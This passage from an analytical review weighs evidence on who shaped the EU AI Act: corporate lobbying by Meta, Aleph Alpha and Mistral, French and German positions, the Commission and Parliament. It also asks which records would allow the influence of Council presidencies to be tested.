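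A meeting is evidence of access but does not establish influence. The influence of Meta's lobbying is easier to test, because the company sent governments 134 pages of detailed amendments that a researcher could compare line by line with later drafts, as one can with member states' comments. Padeiro's master's dissertation examines how Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft tried to influence the Council's stages of the process.

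The evidence on European companies is more specific. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and its founder met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models, and the German government adopted this argument. Mistral was little more than two months old and had 22 employees when it met the head of the Commission's digital department.

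Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that these two companies "tipped the scales". France's transparency authority had forbidden Cédric O to lobby former colleagues in government, but he sat with Mistral's chief executive on a government advisory committee on generative AI. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that the state's highest authority had announced one of Polu's suggestions within a week.

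This is stronger evidence than meeting counts because what governments said matched what companies had asked for. But the American government, BusinessEurope and Bitkom had all argued in 2022 that the law should regulate uses, so German officials did not need to learn the argument from Aleph Alpha. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. The Act still binds model developers, and in December negotiators lowered the compute threshold tenfold, which France disliked. Mistral's chief executive later called the result "perfectly manageable", but that does not show that Mistral shaped it.

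It is also hard to separate European lobbying from American lobbying. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. People involved in the negotiations had noticed American companies lobbying less towards the end, and the journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already under way by then. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. The question is reasonable given the timing, but the timing does not show that the two companies coordinated.

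*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, mainly credits small and medium-sized European companies with softening the rules. It reconstructs the negotiations from June 2022 to December 2023 using official documents, company papers, records of lobbying meetings and press reports. Wang argues that American companies lobbied intensively before June 2023 without persuading lawmakers, and that European companies succeeded afterwards because they had exclusive channels to their governments, more credible information, and values closer to the EU's goal of technological sovereignty.

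The sequence is persuasive, but Wang compares only explanations of why companies might persuade governments (channels, information strategy, credibility). The comparison leaves out the important possibility that a government already wanted a national champion. Such a government would have invited Mistral to dinner anyway. In that case, the company's access resulted from the policy, and its lobbying mainly supplied arguments for it.

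### Large states and their industrial policy

In *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Haziyev (2025) attributes the Act's tiered rules to disputes between France and Germany. The thesis compares the two governments using EU legislative texts, national AI strategies and public statements. Haziyev traces France's push for innovation to its centralised state and its ambition for strategic autonomy, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Haziyev argues that Germany's federal structure, coordinated economy and debates on ethics made it more cautious and more interested in legal clarity.

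France's tradition of a centralised state helps to explain why the country cared so much about models. But it does not explain why France and Germany signed the same paper in November 2023, when their traditions should have led them to different positions. Nor does it explain why France's position changed between May 2022, when it drafted duties for developers, and 2023. Something more recent must have caused that change, most likely the founding of Mistral. Public statements are also a weak guide to what governments say in private.

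The ambassadors' papers reveal more about security. Maggiore and colleagues report that when the ambassadors approved the general approach on 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight governments, including Czechia's, backed France at a later meeting. A year later, France argued in writing that police should be able to search for people by signs of religious or political belief when those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. France and several other states also wanted a longer list of crimes for which police could use real-time facial recognition.

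France did all this as an ordinary member state, after its Council presidency had ended. Its size and persistence seem to have gained it more then than the presidency had. On national security, however, its position already had the support of eight other governments, which had asked for the exclusion in 2021.

### The Commission and Parliament

The Commission's influence is a serious rival explanation for the rules on models, because the Commission suggested both the two tiers and the November compromise. It also attended both the Council's meetings and the trilogues, so it was well placed to find wording that France and Parliament could both accept. Spain may therefore have influenced those articles mainly by choosing when to use the Commission's ideas.

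None of these accounts explains well why some requirements became stricter. Companies did not ask for a general duty on AI literacy, and the Council had removed foreseeable misuse from Article 9. In both cases the stricter rule came from Parliament. Its rapporteurs also insisted on binding rules for models when three large states wanted voluntary codes. But the rapporteurs had more reason than anyone else to reach a deal before the elections, which limited what else they could demand.

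*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2025), one of the few peer-reviewed studies of the negotiation, follows the protection of fundamental rights through successive drafts. According to Wang's summary, it finds that protection rose and fell as the institutions pursued different preferences, and that the final Act protects these rights less effectively than expected. Comparing drafts shows where protection changed, but it is less suited to showing why an institution gave way, since the institution may have conceded in exchange for something in another part of the law.

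*AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), another peer-reviewed study, by Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, statistically compares what companies, campaign groups and other organisations wanted, using responses to public consultations about the Act. Explaining influence requires knowing these preferences, but the study does not measure who got what they wanted.

### What one law can show, and which records would help

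The order of events rules out some explanations for the AI Act's text. ChatGPT cannot have caused drafts that officials wrote months before its release, and Mistral cannot have influenced France's text of May 2022, because the company did not yet exist. But one law is not enough to establish how much influence presidencies usually have. France, Czechia and Spain differed in size, in the stage of the law they handled and in the events around them, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of any one of these factors.

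Counting each paragraph of the Act as a separate case would produce hundreds of observations, but negotiators traded paragraphs against each other, so the cases would not be independent.

More complete national comments would help most with the second condition, because they show who had asked for a change before the presidency made it. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists seven versions of the text from the Czech presidency between July and November 2022, so a researcher can often date a change to within a few weeks. The comments are less complete, with Germany missing from both the main table of 2021 and the Council of the EU's table of February 2022, which covers the later articles.

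The country holding the Council presidency is also missing. Slovenia does not appear in the 2021 table, nor France in the one from February 2022. Governments may stop sending written comments while they are collecting everyone else's. The test then has to rely on what they wrote before their terms, but a position can change within a year, as France's did.

The most useful record of the trilogues is the four-column document with its successive drafts. The Council of the European Union's draft agreement of 21 January 2024 labels the origin of the text row by row, for example "Commission Proposal". A researcher could use these labels to separate Parliament's contributions from the Council's, but not to find out who in the Council wanted a passage or what the other side received in return.

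Only interviews can fill that gap, especially interviews with the officials whom governments told in private how far they would really compromise. The New York University Journal of Law & Business published five interviews with policymakers and practitioners in 2024. A proper study would need many more and would have to check them against the documents, because negotiators tend to remember their own part as decisive.

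Researchers could repeat the test on the 2026 amendment with better material. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains comments from 21 governments on the second draft, this time including Germany's. Finland, for example, warned that adding new prohibited practices could complicate and delay the law. Within weeks, the Council's mandate included a ban on nudification apps, as France and Spain had requested. Cyprus, which held the presidency, is not among the 21, so researchers would have to look for its view of the ban in earlier papers or interviews.
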